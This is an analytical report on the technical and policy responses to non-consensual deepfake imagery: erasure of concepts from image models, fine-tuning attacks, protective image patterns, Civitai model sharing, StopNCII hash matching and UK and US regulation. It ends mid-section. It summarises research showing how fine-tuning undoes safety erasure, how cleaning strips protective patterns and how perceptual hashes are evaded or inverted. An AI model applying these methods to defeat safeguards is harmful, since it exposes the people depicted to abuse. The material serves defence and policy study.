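Open release has helped research a great deal. Verma and colleagues could count training pictures, and Lu and colleagues could erase celebrities from models, only because Stability AI had made its early models public. Stability AI's *Stable Safety* argues that open models let researchers and authorities "look under the hood". That is true of the parameters, but they can see less when the developer keeps the training data secret.

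Ordinary users also benefit from open models. A family can restore a great-grandmother's portrait on its own computer without sending private photographs to a company, paying only for the machine and electricity. A small business can build a product on a model that nobody can withdraw, whereas people who relied on Sora lost it when OpenAI changed its plans. Without open models, a few companies would decide what images everyone may make, and some of their rules would block a fair amount of political satire.

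Kamachee and colleagues argue that developers who train on sexual material, add few safeguards and then release the weights contribute to abuse that they could have foreseen. They trace much of the growth in synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery after 2022 to Stable Diffusion and the tools that people built around it. They know of no evidence that anyone used DALL·E 2, a hosted model from the same year, to make such pictures of particular people on a large scale. However, pictures made with hosted models are harder for researchers to find, and Grok, a hosted model with weak checks, has since done enormous damage.

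Defenders of open release can argue that capable models are already on people's computers, so one more adds little harm. Black Forest Labs used similar reasoning when it compared FLUX.2 with rival models before deciding to release it. Kamachee and colleagues reply that requiring extra effort deters some people even when it can't stop everyone. Many perpetrators in the surveys said they were experimenting or joking, which supports that reply. New models also tend to be more realistic and easier to use, so the existence of older models is a weak excuse for releasing a better one without safeguards.

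The case for withholding a model's parameters is strongest for models that edit photographs of people, because safeguards based on names don't help there. A developer could first offer such a model through a hosted service, learn how people misuse it, and release the parameters only if deliberate attempts to train away the model's suppression of nudity fail. Families and small businesses would have to wait for the private, free version, and some might never get it. In the meantime, researchers could work with the parameters under an agreement.

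## What fine-tuning does to the safeguards, and where altered models are shared

A developer can suppress nudity or remove a politician's likeness from a model before releasing it, but people who download the model often train it further, many for harmless reasons such as adding a drawing style or the look of a pet. Such training can restore what the developer removed and add the face of someone the model couldn't depict before.

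### How an adapter works

An image model consists largely of grids of numbers. Adjusting all of them takes a lot of memory, so most people who fine-tune a model use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original grid W fixed and adds a correction:

W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, or a million numbers. B has 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 1,000 columns. Together, B and A hold 16,000 numbers, 1.6% as many as W. Multiplying B by A still gives a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, so the correction can change every number in W.

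The drawback is that the changes can't all be independent. If B were a single column (1, 2) and A a single row (3, 4), the rows of their product would be (3, 4) and (6, 8), the second being twice the first. In the larger example, every row of the correction is a mixture of the same eight rows, so the adapter is said to have rank eight. This is enough to teach a model one face, presumably because the model can already depict people in different poses, clothes and light. The training needs only a few photographs and a home computer.

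The finished adapter contains only B and A, so the file is small, and it works with any copy of the original model. Bariach and colleagues point out that adapters extend the risk of financial harm from celebrities to private people, some of whom have had trouble finding or keeping work after being targeted by earlier kinds of sexual deepfake. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) reports that adapters can also teach a model sexual content. They can therefore undo a developer's safeguards as well as add a face.

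### Whether erased people stay erased

Even well-meant training can restore a model's ability to depict people who were erased from it. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with each of seven methods. They then trained the altered models on pictures of other celebrities and used face-recognition software to check whether the models could again depict the erased ones.

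| Method | Erased celebrities recognised before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% |
| SHS | 7.5% | 89.3% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% |
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% |

The further training almost completely reversed ESD's erasure of these people, although nobody had intended it to. Even MACE, which did well in the earlier hundred-celebrity tests, lost much of its effect.

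UCE held up far better. It uses a formula to redirect a name to something general, such as "a person", and changes only the layers that connect words to the picture. Suriyakumar and colleagues think this directness makes it durable. But UCE did poorly in Sun and colleagues' similar test even without further training, so its success seems to depend heavily on the setup. A stable result can also mean that little was erased in the first place. When Suriyakumar and colleagues used UCE against violent, hateful and similar content, 65% of the test pictures were still unsafe before further training and 67% afterwards.

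They also studied a simplified, linear model mathematically to explain why erased subjects return. Further training pushes a model's parameters in certain directions, and some of these may overlap with the directions that the erasure cleared. If the erasure was complete, the size of the push back into the cleared directions is at least

2 × √(1 − α) × √γ

γ measures the overlap, from 0 for none to 1 for complete, and 1 − α is the share of noise in the picture at that step of training. Because of the square root, an overlap of 0.01 guarantees a tenth of the push that a complete overlap would. Real image generators aren't linear, so the formula can't predict the rates in the table. But it makes the result less surprising, since learning to draw some famous faces by name probably overlaps a good deal with learning to draw others.

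Pictures of other celebrities are fairly close to the erased subject. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested fine-tuning on a less closely related subject. They erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and then taught the model to draw a particular dog. The table gives the share of test prompts that produced nudity, for standard prompts and for prompts an attacker had optimised to get around the erasure.

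| Method | Standard prompts, before the dog | After the dog | Optimised prompts, before the dog | After the dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 44% | 50% | 76% | 91% |
| UCE | 28% | 54% | 86% | 89% |
| FMN | 52% | 83% | 94% | 95% |
| SPM | 44% | 58% | 92% | 94% |
| Co-Erasing | 2% | 30% | 12% | 77% |
| ResAlign | 12% | 14% | 38% | 38% |
| SHACE | 2% | 6% | 14% | 26% |

As in the earlier nudity tests, the detector also counted feet, armpits and bellies, but the comparison between methods is still useful. Co-Erasing was as good as any method at release, so a developer who tested only then would not have known that fine-tuning the model on a few pictures of a dog would weaken the safeguard.

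### Safeguards built to survive training

ResAlign and SHACE held up best in that test because their designers had planned for further training. ResAlign simulates later fine-tuning while it erases. SHACE, Li and colleagues' own method, first finds attention heads, small units inside the model, that barely change during ordinary fine-tuning. It leaves 30 of these alone and makes the erasure elsewhere. The theory is that later training tends to return these stable heads to their original behaviour, undoing any erasure stored in them.

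Li and colleagues' own checks support the method better than the theory. They erased guns from the model and again taught it the dog. When the erasure could change every head, 34% of standard prompts then produced a gun, compared with 6% for SHACE. But protecting 30 random heads lowered the rate to 4%, as did protecting the 30 least stable ones. SHACE did better against optimised prompts, at 16% compared with 42% for the random heads, but most of that gap existed before they taught the model the dog, when the rates were 10% and 34%.

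Teaching a model about a dog is a mild test of its safeguards, because someone who wants sexual pictures will train the model on sexual pictures. Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither SHACE nor similar methods can guarantee protection against this. *Patronus* (2025) addresses this harder case by having the developer repeatedly simulate the attack while building the safeguard. The developer trains a copy of the model on sexual images, measures how well the copy has learned to produce them, and adjusts the original so that the same training would work less well next time.

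The researchers tested Patronus on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Without further training, 3% of a set of sexual prompts succeeded on the protected model, compared with 40% on the unprotected one, and ordinary pictures looked about as good as before. Deliberate training defeated ESD and another older method almost immediately. The model protected by Patronus began to produce some unsafe pictures only when the attacker used about 10 times as much data and 25 times as much computation. *GIFT* (2025) describes a similar method, which resisted harmful training better than ESD and an earlier defence called IMMA.

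A 25-fold increase in the attacker's effort is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because the effort was very small to begin with and is needed only once. As soon as one person has trained the safeguard away, they can upload the result, and everyone else can download an unprotected model. A safeguard of this sort might discourage someone working alone, but it mostly just delays a community that shares its files.

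These defences also target subjects such as nudity, guns and painting styles, not new faces. A developer could try to make a model that can't learn any new face, but this would also stop people from making adapters of themselves or a consenting friend. Nobody has yet shown that the suppression of nudity, the safeguard that matters most to private people, survives a determined effort to remove it.

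### Protecting the photographs instead

People can also try to protect their photographs. Before posting a picture, they add a faint pattern designed to spoil any training on it. Training reduces the model's error in predicting the noise in a picture. The person in the photograph wants the opposite, so the protection software looks for the change δ that makes the error large:

maximise ‖ε_θ(x + δ) − ε‖², with no colour value in δ larger than η

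Here x is the model's internal representation of the photograph, ε is the noise, and ε_θ is the model's prediction of that noise. The limit η keeps the pattern faint. In recent tests, η was 12 out of 255.

The model changes as it trains, so a pattern that confuses it at the start may stop working. Anti-DreamBooth, the first method designed to disrupt this training, is named after DreamBooth, a popular way of teaching a model a new subject. It trains a stand-in model and recalculates the pattern as the stand-in learns.

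In *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, Park, Kang and Ahn (2026) compared their new method, PDM, with nine others on photographs of 20 people. They trained an adapter on each person's protected pictures, then scored how often the resulting images contained a detectable face and how closely that face resembled the person. The table shows some of the methods, and lower scores mean better protection.

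| Protection | Likeness score | Time per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.443 | – |
| MetaCloak | 0.331 | 28 minutes |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.311 | 92 seconds |
| PhotoGuard | 0.151 | 4 seconds |
| PDM, with a pattern about as visible as the others' | 0.084 | 1 second |
| PDM, full strength | 0.061 | 1 second |

Anti-DreamBooth reduced the score by only about 30%, while PDM reduced it by more than 80%, even with the fainter pattern. With one of the other methods, the score was slightly higher than with no protection. PDM does better partly because it pushes the model's errors in the same direction for every photograph, so the model learns one consistent mistake. Errors that vary between photographs don't add up in this way. PDM is also faster. It would take about nine minutes to protect 500 photographs on a fast graphics card, while Anti-DreamBooth could take up to 13 hours.

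In that comparison, the person training the adapter used the photographs as they were. A more careful person would first clean off the protective patterns. *Fragile by Design* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four protection methods, including Anti-DreamBooth, under conditions that favoured the defenders, and none still worked after cleaning. The patterns were also often visible, so someone training an adapter could see that the photographs needed cleaning.

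Newer methods take this into account. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) presents AntiPure, which keeps more of its effect after cleaning than earlier methods do. It aims to make the resulting pictures look worse, since it can't ruin them completely. Park and colleagues trained PDM to withstand only light processing. *KVeil* (2026), the winning entry in a competition to protect videos, still interfered with a model's learning of a face at the end of a fairly long training run.

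Protection also tends to work best on the models it was designed for. *Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits* (2025) studies the related problem of protecting photographs against editing, and finds that existing protection weakens substantially on other models. Its proposed method transfers better. But the protection on a photograph posted today has to withstand every model and cleaning tool that appears later, and the owner can't add a better pattern to copies others have saved.

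A pattern also doesn't protect pictures that people and their friends have already posted. Chen and colleagues warn of "a false sense of security", which seems a fair description if people start posting pictures they would otherwise have kept private. Software like PDM might still stop someone who gives up after one bad result. The software would be most useful if social networks applied it automatically, since few people will run it on every photograph themselves.

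### Counting the models people share

People can avoid the effort of training an adapter by downloading one, which takes almost none. In the best count available, Hawkins and colleagues found almost 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people, which were downloaded almost 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024.

Nearly all of these models come from a search of Civitai for models that their creators had tagged "Celebrity". The search found 34,439, of which 80% were also tagged as LoRA adapters. The well-known finding that 96% of the models depict women comes from a separate, smaller set. The researchers searched Civitai and Hugging Face, a large site for sharing AI models, for versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux. They dropped those with few downloads, read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349, and identified about 2,080 as models of real people. Of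 the 100 most downloaded models in the larger set, 97 depicted women.

The count depends on creators tagging their work accurately, and it leaves out anything shared privately. Downloads, which averaged about 430 per model, are even harder to interpret, because one person may have downloaded dozens of models, and a model may have produced thousands of pictures or none. Hawkins and colleagues didn't generate any pictures, for good ethical reasons, so they can't say how many of the models were used for NCII. Creators had tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" and well under 1% "nude" or "nsfw", but Civitai's ban on sexual images of real people gave creators a reason to avoid more explicit tags.

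That rule covered the pictures on the site, including the samples that advertised a model, but not what the model could produce on somebody's computer, so a creator could comply by displaying a few respectable portraits. Hugging Face's policy was stricter and forbade content published without the explicit consent of the people shown, yet the researchers found nearly 200 models of real people there.

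Uploads of celebrity models jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux. By December, 44% of new Flux adapters on Civitai depicted real people. Hawkins and colleagues attribute this to Flux's quality and to how easily people can fine-tune it. Alper and colleagues found that Flux reproduces famous faces from their names less faithfully than older models do, which may also have increased users' need for adapters. If so, keeping names out of the training data moved some of the demand to Civitai.

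A few people did much of the uploading. One user posted 975 of the celebrity models, while half of the 2,804 uploaders posted just one. Money doesn't seem to have been the main motive, because tips for all these models came to only about $1,500.

### What people paid for

Civitai also let users offer a reward, or "bounty", to whoever best fulfilled a request. Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025, most of them for adapters. They identified 323 requests to depict a real person, of which 289 were for women, 31 for men and three for others. Actors were by far the largest group. Four requesters said that the person was themselves or their wife, one of them only after other users had objected, but nobody could verify these claims. *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People*, by the technology news site 404 Media, describes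 at least one request for a private person with no significant presence online.

Only 24 of the 323 requests were openly sexual. That number is probably too low, because the AI model that sorted the requests rejected explicit sample images, so the researchers had to classify those requests by their titles and descriptions. The count also reflects only what people were willing to write, and someone who pays for an innocent-looking adapter of an actress can later use it to make sexual images of her.

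Civitai's safeguards worked unevenly. The site attached a notice to some requests that only non-sexual images of the person were allowed, along with a way to request removal. The notice appeared on 86% of the non-sexual requests for real people but only 14 of the 24 sexual ones (58%). In August 2024 the site banned requests for real people, but they continued to appear.

Civitai could enforce a rule when it tried. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site for making photorealistic pictures of children, and Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed for child abuse images. It could also find thousands of models with an actress's name in the title.

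### The payment firms step in

The threat to its income finally changed Civitai's policy on real people. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, the site first stopped creators from earning money from content showing real people and made that content harder to find. On 22 May 2025, it announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) calls this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and also mentions new laws in the United States and Europe.

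The ban covered public figures and private people, and innocent pictures as well as sexual ones. It even covered fan art of Indiana Jones, because he looks like Harrison Ford. A user's adapter of her own face also had to be removed.

Civitai let uploaders access their banned models for a short time before removing them. This was considerate towards people who had made something harmless, but it also made it easy to move the harmful models elsewhere. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users reuploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, despite that site's rule on consent.

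Other hosts came under the same pressure. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art, another site for sharing models, "temporarily" restricted pornographic content and depictions of real celebrities. Civitai later launched a version of its site that takes card payments through Stripe, and it credits its moderation for the deal.

Developers of the original models also have some influence. When Stability AI banned sexually explicit uses of its models in July 2025, Civitai removed Stability AI's core models from its on-site generator (Civitai, *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change*, 2025).

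### Less abuse, or the same abuse elsewhere

Civitai had more than 34,000 celebrity models at the end of 2024 and was gaining over 2,000 a month. Unless it had already removed many of them, the 5,000 models reuploaded to Hugging Face were at most about 15% of what it took down. This suggests that not all of the material moved, but 15% is not an estimate of the total that did, because other models have surely gone to private groups or smaller sites, where nobody has counted them.

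A model also does less damage on an obscure site than on a popular one. Civitai had 12 to 13 million visitors a month by late 2024, with a search page, sample pictures and a marketplace for requests. The casual users in the surveys of perpetrators may well give up if the popular site no longer has what they want, though committed users will ask in a forum or train an adapter themselves.

A supplier's pressure on a site can weaken if another supplier wants the business. During an earlier dispute, a new filter blocked sexual content on Civitai's own generator. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* quotes an update to users saying that the site had found a potential new computing supplier and that such content "could be back as soon as tomorrow". Payment companies are harder to replace than computing suppliers because a few of them handle most card payments,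 which is probably why their pressure worked where criticism had not.

Finding out whether abuse fell would require counting models and downloads across all the main sites before and after May 2025, and ideally asking victims too. Without such a study, the most reasonable guess is that the bans reduced casual use but had little effect on determined users. The bans also don't remove the 15 million copies that people had already downloaded.

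The bans mainly benefit actresses, singers and influencers, since strangers want to download adapters of them. They do much less for current and former partners, the most common targets in the surveys, because strangers rarely share adapters of them and an editing model needs only a photograph.

App stores could help more with those cases by keeping nudification apps off phones, which would remove an easy option for people who wouldn't install anything complicated. The stores have little control over adapters, which people download from websites and run on their own computers. The apps' operators can also move to a website, so the stores would probably have the same mixed success as the payment firms.

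Payment firms also make poor regulators of what people may create. They answer to their shareholders, and a site that loses its card payments cannot appeal to a court. They have also been inconsistent. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* found that Stripe did business with Civitai while Stripe's published rules excluded adult services. A nervous payment firm could just as easily object to an adapter for drawing caricatures of a finance minister. In this case the firms pushed Civitai to do something it should have done years earlier, but their rule did not distinguish between Indiana Jones and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

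Civitai says it is working with others on ways to verify consent, which might allow some models of real people to return. A host could compare a live photograph of the uploader with the pictures an adapter produces, and accept the adapter only if they show the same person. Uploaders should know that they can't withdraw an adapter from anyone who has already downloaded it.

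## Matching known images by hash

Removing adapters from a website does not remove the pictures people have already made with them. Other websites can still recognise such a picture by its perceptual hash and stop users from posting it again, without keeping a copy or knowing who it shows. A perceptual hash is a short code that is computed from an image and stays nearly the same when somebody resizes or recompresses the image.

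### How PDQ compares two pictures

Facebook released a perceptual hash called PDQ as open-source software in 2019. It turns a picture into 256 bits, each a 1 or a 0, in four steps:

1. The software converts the picture to shades of grey, blurs it slightly and shrinks it to a grid of 64 by 64 points.
2. It describes the grid as a sum of wave patterns, which range from broad bands of light and dark to fine stripes.
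3. It keeps the strengths of 256 of the broadest patterns and discards the rest.
4. It finds the median of those strengths, then writes a 1 for each strength above the median and a 0 for each of the others.

Resizing a picture hardly affects the code because every picture is converted to a small grid of the same size. Recompression mostly changes fine detail, which the third step discards.

To compare two pictures, the software counts the positions where their codes differ. Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, write this as a share of all the bits:

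δ(x, y) = (1/k) × Σ |hᵢ(x) − hᵢ(y)|

Here k is the number of bits, and hᵢ(x) is the bit in position i of picture x's code. Facebook recommends treating two pictures as the same if at most 31 of the 256 bits (about 12%) differ. The invented codes below have only 16 bits, so a similar cutoff would be two bits.

| Picture | Code | Bits that differ from the original | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 1011 0010 0110 1001 | – | – |
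| A recompressed copy | 1011 0010 0101 1001 | 2 | Match |
| An unrelated picture | 0110 1010 1100 0101 | 8 | No match |

The hashes of unrelated pictures usually differ in about half their bits, as in the last row. For PDQ, that is about 128 bits, far above the cutoff of 31.

### From the victim's phone to the website

The main service that uses such hashes for adults is StopNCII, which Meta developed with the British charity SWGfL and launched in late 2021. Suppose a woman's former partner sends her a faked nude picture of herself and threatens to post it. According to the service's home page, *Stop Non-Consensual Intimate Image Abuse*, she can use StopNCII if she is an adult and was one when the picture was taken, if it shows her nude, semi-nude or in a sexual act, and if she still has the file.

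She selects the picture on her phone, which computes the hash, and only the hash leaves the phone. StopNCII's *FAQ* explains that she gets a case number and a PIN and doesn't have to give her name. If she loses them, she can no longer check or withdraw her case, because the service has no other way to link it to her. StopNCII sends the hash to the participating companies, and later to any that join.

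If somebody uploads a matching picture to Instagram, Meta reviews it against its own rules and decides whether to remove it. StopNCII can't order a removal, so one company may take the picture down while another leaves it up. StopNCII's staff never see the picture, which protects the woman's privacy but means nobody has checked what picture the hash was made from. A finance minister could submit an embarrassing news photograph, and the companies would find out only when they reviewed a match.

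People who were under 18 in a picture can use Take It Down, a service of the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). The service computes a PDQ hash of the picture on their device and sends the hash to companies such as TikTok and OnlyFans, which review matches and remove the pictures. Hawkes and colleagues report that people submitted 89,000 hashes in 2023.

### What the figures show

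SWGfL's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025) reports that the service had handled more than 785,000 cases by November 2025, or about two and a half pictures per case. The number of pictures had almost doubled in a year. The picture totals count the hashes people created, as SWGfL's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect Over 1,000,000 Images Online* makes clear about the previous year's total. A picture counts as protected even if nobody tries to post it or somebody posts it on a website that doesn't take part.

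There is much less evidence about how many pictures the hashes have stopped. Microsoft reported in *An update on our approach to tackling intimate image abuse* (2024) that it had taken action on 268,899 images in its search engine, Bing, by the end of August 2024. This shows that the hashes do find pictures in circulation. But many of the 268,899 could be copies of the same picture, and hiding a search result doesn't remove the picture from the website that hosts it. Reddit has said its own analysis found that matches reduced users' exposure to such material, but it gave no figure.

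StopNCII's home page also lists a removal rate of over 90% and more than 300,000 pictures removed. Those figures are for the Revenge Porn Helpline, the SWGfL service that runs StopNCII, and don't measure hash matching.

Ofcom says in its *Statement* (2026) on intimate image abuse that the evidence suggests hash matching is effective at detecting these images. However, no independent evaluation seems to have measured how much it reduces their spread. The companies could provide much of the data for such a study, starting with the share of hashes that have ever matched anything and the share of matches that moderators confirmed. They have little obligation to do so in the United States. Harlan and colleagues note that the new federal law on intimate images doesn't require platforms to include non-consensual intimate imagery in their transparency reports.

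SWGfL named 17 participating services in November 2025, including Facebook, TikTok, Reddit, Snap, OnlyFans, X and Aylo, the owner of Pornhub. Google and the messaging service Telegram weren't on the list. Hash matching doesn't work on most private messaging, because encryption prevents the service from seeing the pictures. Microsoft's *Strengthening our approach to tackling non-consensual intimate imagery* (2026) announced in May that the company had extended matching from Bing to OneDrive, Xbox and the free version of Teams.

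Google took much longer than its rivals to adopt the hashes, although Bloomberg found in 2023 that Google's search engine sent more visitors to deepfake sites than any other source. The Star's *Google plans partnership to fight nonconsensual images* (2025) reports that Google told British lawmakers in April 2024 that it had "policy and practical concerns about the interoperability of the database". *Developing a new partnership to combat non-consensual intimate imagery on Search* (Hunt, 2025) announced in September 2025 that Google would start using the hashes "over the next few months" to find and remove pictures from search results.

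Google doesn't appear to have confirmed since then that it has started. In February 2026, *A simpler way to remove explicit images from Search* (Wong, 2026) announced a new form for reporting such pictures to Google and an optional filter on similar searches, but didn't mention StopNCII.

### Edited copies and false matches

A perceptual hash handles some edits much better than others. Cropping a picture shifts its contents on the small grid, which can change many of the broad patterns. StopNCII's FAQ warns that the hash may miss a picture that has been cropped or filtered, and that the victim then has to submit the new version separately. The FAQ doesn't give the miss rate for either kind of edit, so victims can't tell how much protection one hash provides.

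Besides cropping a picture, someone who wants to avoid detection can alter it so that it looks almost the same but no longer matches the original's hash. Hawkes and colleagues list several earlier studies in which researchers defeated PDQ or PhotoDNA, a similar Microsoft hash that StopNCII also uses, in this way. Hash matching therefore works better against people who repost a file they found than against a determined former partner.

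Videos are easier to disguise than images because StopNCII hashes them with MD5, a cryptographic hash that produces a completely different code if the file changes at all. If a website recompresses a video, the new version's code will no longer match the original's. In its FAQ, StopNCII suggests also submitting a few screenshots, mainly to catch the still image that websites show as a preview.

Unrelated pictures should rarely match, because their codes are usually far apart. But, as with face matching, a tiny error rate adds up over many comparisons. Suppose unrelated pictures match once in a trillion comparisons, and a website checks 100 million new pictures a day against 2 million hashes. It would make 200 trillion comparisons a day and get about 200 false matches. Whether reviewers would find that a nuisance depends on the number of true matches, which the websites don't publish.

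False matches are more likely between pictures that look alike. A performer on OnlyFans may sell one photograph from a session and keep another private. If the private one leaks and she submits it, its hash may also match the one she is selling. Nudified pictures can cause the same problem because the edit may leave the face and background unchanged. PDQ ignores fine detail, so the hash of the fake might also match the original, such as a holiday photograph on the victim's own page.

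People can also cause false matches on purpose. Researchers have altered harmless pictures until their hashes matched those of harmful ones. Someone could similarly submit the hash of a doctored picture to get an innocent one taken down. A human reviewer would notice the error immediately, but a system that deletes every match automatically would remove the innocent picture.

### What a hash reveals

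NCMEC has told users that nobody can recreate their pictures from the hashes they share. Hawkes and colleagues tested this on PDQ, PhotoDNA and two other hashing algorithms. They trained a model on 1,000 celebrity photographs paired with their hashes, then gave it only the hashes of other photographs. Training took about 86 hours on a graphics card from 2015. The reconstructed portraits often had the right hair colour, hair length and face shape, along with some of the background.

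The researchers judged the reconstructions from PhotoDNA to be the closest. The PDQ reconstructions were convincing faces but looked less like the person. When the researchers computed new PDQ hashes from these reconstructions, 54.8% of the bits agreed with the original hash on average, and 69.5% in the best case. Unrelated pictures agree on about half their bits, so by this measure the average PDQ reconstruction was only slightly better than chance, although Hawkes and colleagues argue that even 50% agreement means recovering half of a picture's features. The hash of the best reconstruction still differed from the original in 78 bits, so PDQ would not have matched the two.

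Other measures gave higher scores, up to 96.9% agreement for PDQ. But the training pictures were all celebrity portraits, which already resemble one another. The researchers didn't test pictures of bodies, and they expect that more training would produce closer likenesses. These results suggest that a hash leaks some information about the picture, so companies should protect it almost as carefully as the picture itself, from their own staff as well as from hackers.

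Hawkes and colleagues propose using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that would compare the victims' hashes with the hashes of all the pictures a company stores and reveal only those that appear in both sets. The company would therefore learn nothing about a picture that nobody had uploaded. The researchers had not yet built a version suited to a few hashes on one side and billions on the other, with an organisation such as NCMEC in between. The comparison would also have to allow for small differences between hashes, because exact matching would miss many recompressed copies. The company would have to repeat the comparison as new uploads arrived.

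In the meantime, the researchers advise people to submit only pictures that are already online or likely to appear soon on a participating website. But StopNCII encourages anyone who is merely worried to open a case. If a woman's former partner is threatening to post a picture, submitting it seems clearly right, because the picture would hurt her far more than a rough reconstruction with no name attached. The researchers' caution makes more sense for someone who has shared a picture with a trusted partner and has no particular reason to worry. The researchers wrote to NCMEC twice in 2023 about their findings and got no reply.

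### When every picture is new

Hash matching works best when people repost one picture many times, as often happens with a leaked photograph. An image generator can make 20 different nude pictures of the same woman in a few minutes, each with its own hash. If she submits only the one she has seen, the other 19 can still spread. David Wright, SWGfL's chief executive, said in an interview reported by The Star that "the hash is not going to trap" a new synthetic image.

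X was already a StopNCII partner in November 2025, a month before Grok's account began posting millions of sexualised pictures of its users. Hash matching could not have stopped those pictures from appearing, because they were new. At most, it could have helped victims stop copies from spreading afterwards.

Victims also need a copy of the picture. StopNCII accepts deepfakes, but a woman who has only heard that a fake is going around a group chat has nothing to submit. She can ask someone to send it to her, but then she has to look at it and perhaps keep it on her phone until she has created the hash. StopNCII doesn't allow a friend to do the submission for her, according to its FAQ.

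Some victims do know enough to make a report. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) gives figures from Report Remove, a British service for children. In the first six months of 2026, the service received 420 reports of pictures that children believed somebody had faked or altered, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The number may have risen because more children were targeted or because more learned about the service.

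Companies that find a picture themselves can help victims who have no copy. Meta said in November 2025 that it would soon use StopNCII to share the hashes of intimate pictures it had removed from its own apps with other companies. Moderators would have reviewed these pictures, so their hashes would be more trustworthy than unchecked ones. Meta would still have to find each picture before it could share the hash.

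### Whether generators could use the same lists

OpenAI already checks uploads for known child abuse images, and a generator could also check uploads against StopNCII's hashes. This would catch a user who uploaded a leaked nude photograph and asked for a video based on it. It would not catch ordinary nudification, which starts from a clothed photograph, because StopNCII accepts only intimate pictures. A mainstream generator should refuse both requests anyway, so the check would matter more on services that allow pornography. However, the operators of nudification apps are unlikely to adopt it voluntarily.

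A list of clothed photographs might partly fill the gap. People could submit hashes of their social media pictures, and generators would refuse to edit matching uploads. This would be less intrusive than a register of faces because a PDQ hash is not designed to identify someone in a different photograph. For the same reason, the list would not protect pictures that were never submitted, and a former partner probably has some that the person never posted or has forgotten. The list would also need some proof of who is in each picture. Otherwise, a finance minister's staff could submit her press photographs to stop people from turning them into cartoons.

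Companies that run image generators could do more by contributing hashes. If a company's later review finds that its checks let through a nude picture of a real person, the company can compute a hash from its own copy and send the hash to websites where the user might post the picture. The person depicted would not have to find the picture first, or even know about it. The company would need to have kept the image, and its reviewers would have to be fairly sure that the person was real and hadn't consented.

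Smaller companies can join StopNCII without a full partnership. Its page *Approved Participants* describes a lighter membership for organisations that only want to use the hashes. A generator that also contributed hashes would need a further arrangement, perhaps like Meta's.

### What Ofcom now requires

Hash matching used to be voluntary in Britain, but since 30 September 2026 Ofcom has expected many websites to use it against intimate images of adults. Ofcom wants these websites to use a database at least as good as StopNCII's. Ofcom (2026) says that a company without hash matching must show that its other measures are equally effective.

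Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), which went to Parliament in June, applies the measure to services at high risk of intimate image abuse if they mainly host pornography, offer file storage and sharing, or have more than 700,000 British users a month. It also covers large services at medium risk. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* (2026) contains a corresponding measure for large general search services, which presumably include Google.

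Under the June text, a service has to check the public pictures and videos it already hosts within a reasonable time, and new ones before or soon after British users can see them. The service has to review a picture the first time it matches an unverified hash. It may remove later matches automatically if it is confident enough in the results. This is a sensible compromise, because it prevents the finance minister from censoring a news photograph, and victims don't have to wait for a moderator every time somebody reposts a confirmed picture.

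The text also says that if a moderator finds that a matching picture is innocent, the service should remove the hash from its list only if it is identical to the picture's hash. A near match may be a different picture that happens to look similar, and deleting the hash would leave the real victim unprotected. Services must weigh missed pictures against false matches when they set the cutoff, keep a written record of their reasons and review the balance at least every six months. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) says that services which set a loose cutoff or use unverified hashes will probably need more human review. It also tells them to look for missed pictures, for instance through user reports and sampling. If Ofcom published the results, they would provide much of the missing evaluation.

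By late October, Ofcom had opened investigations into two pornography services that it declined to name, according to its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). It had also contacted 25 services that it considered high-risk. Several were adopting StopNCII's hashes, and several others had blocked British visitors instead. A block makes the pictures harder to find in Britain, but people elsewhere can still see them, including a British victim's relatives abroad.

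In STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say*, an Ofcom official says that victims will now "need to report it once". That is true of an unaltered picture on participating websites, but not of a cropped copy that the hash misses or a newly generated picture. One woman in the article said that the websites and their moderators should be responsible, and Adam Dodge, founder of an American group against abuse through technology, has similarly objected that StopNCII leaves the work to victims.

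Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) on additional safety measures, published in November, goes further for children by recommending that certain services use software that can detect previously unidentified child abuse images. Unlike with a nude picture of an adult, the software doesn't have to establish consent. Ofcom plans to consult next spring on using detection software against a broader range of harms.

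## Removal on request

Hash matching works only on a picture that somebody has already submitted or reviewed. When a new fake appears on a website, the person shown usually has to find it and ask the website to remove it. American law long gave websites little reason to agree, except in copyright cases. Since 19 May 2026, the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) has required many of them to comply within 48 hours. The Act is separate from Take It Down, the hashing service for children.

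### What the Act requires

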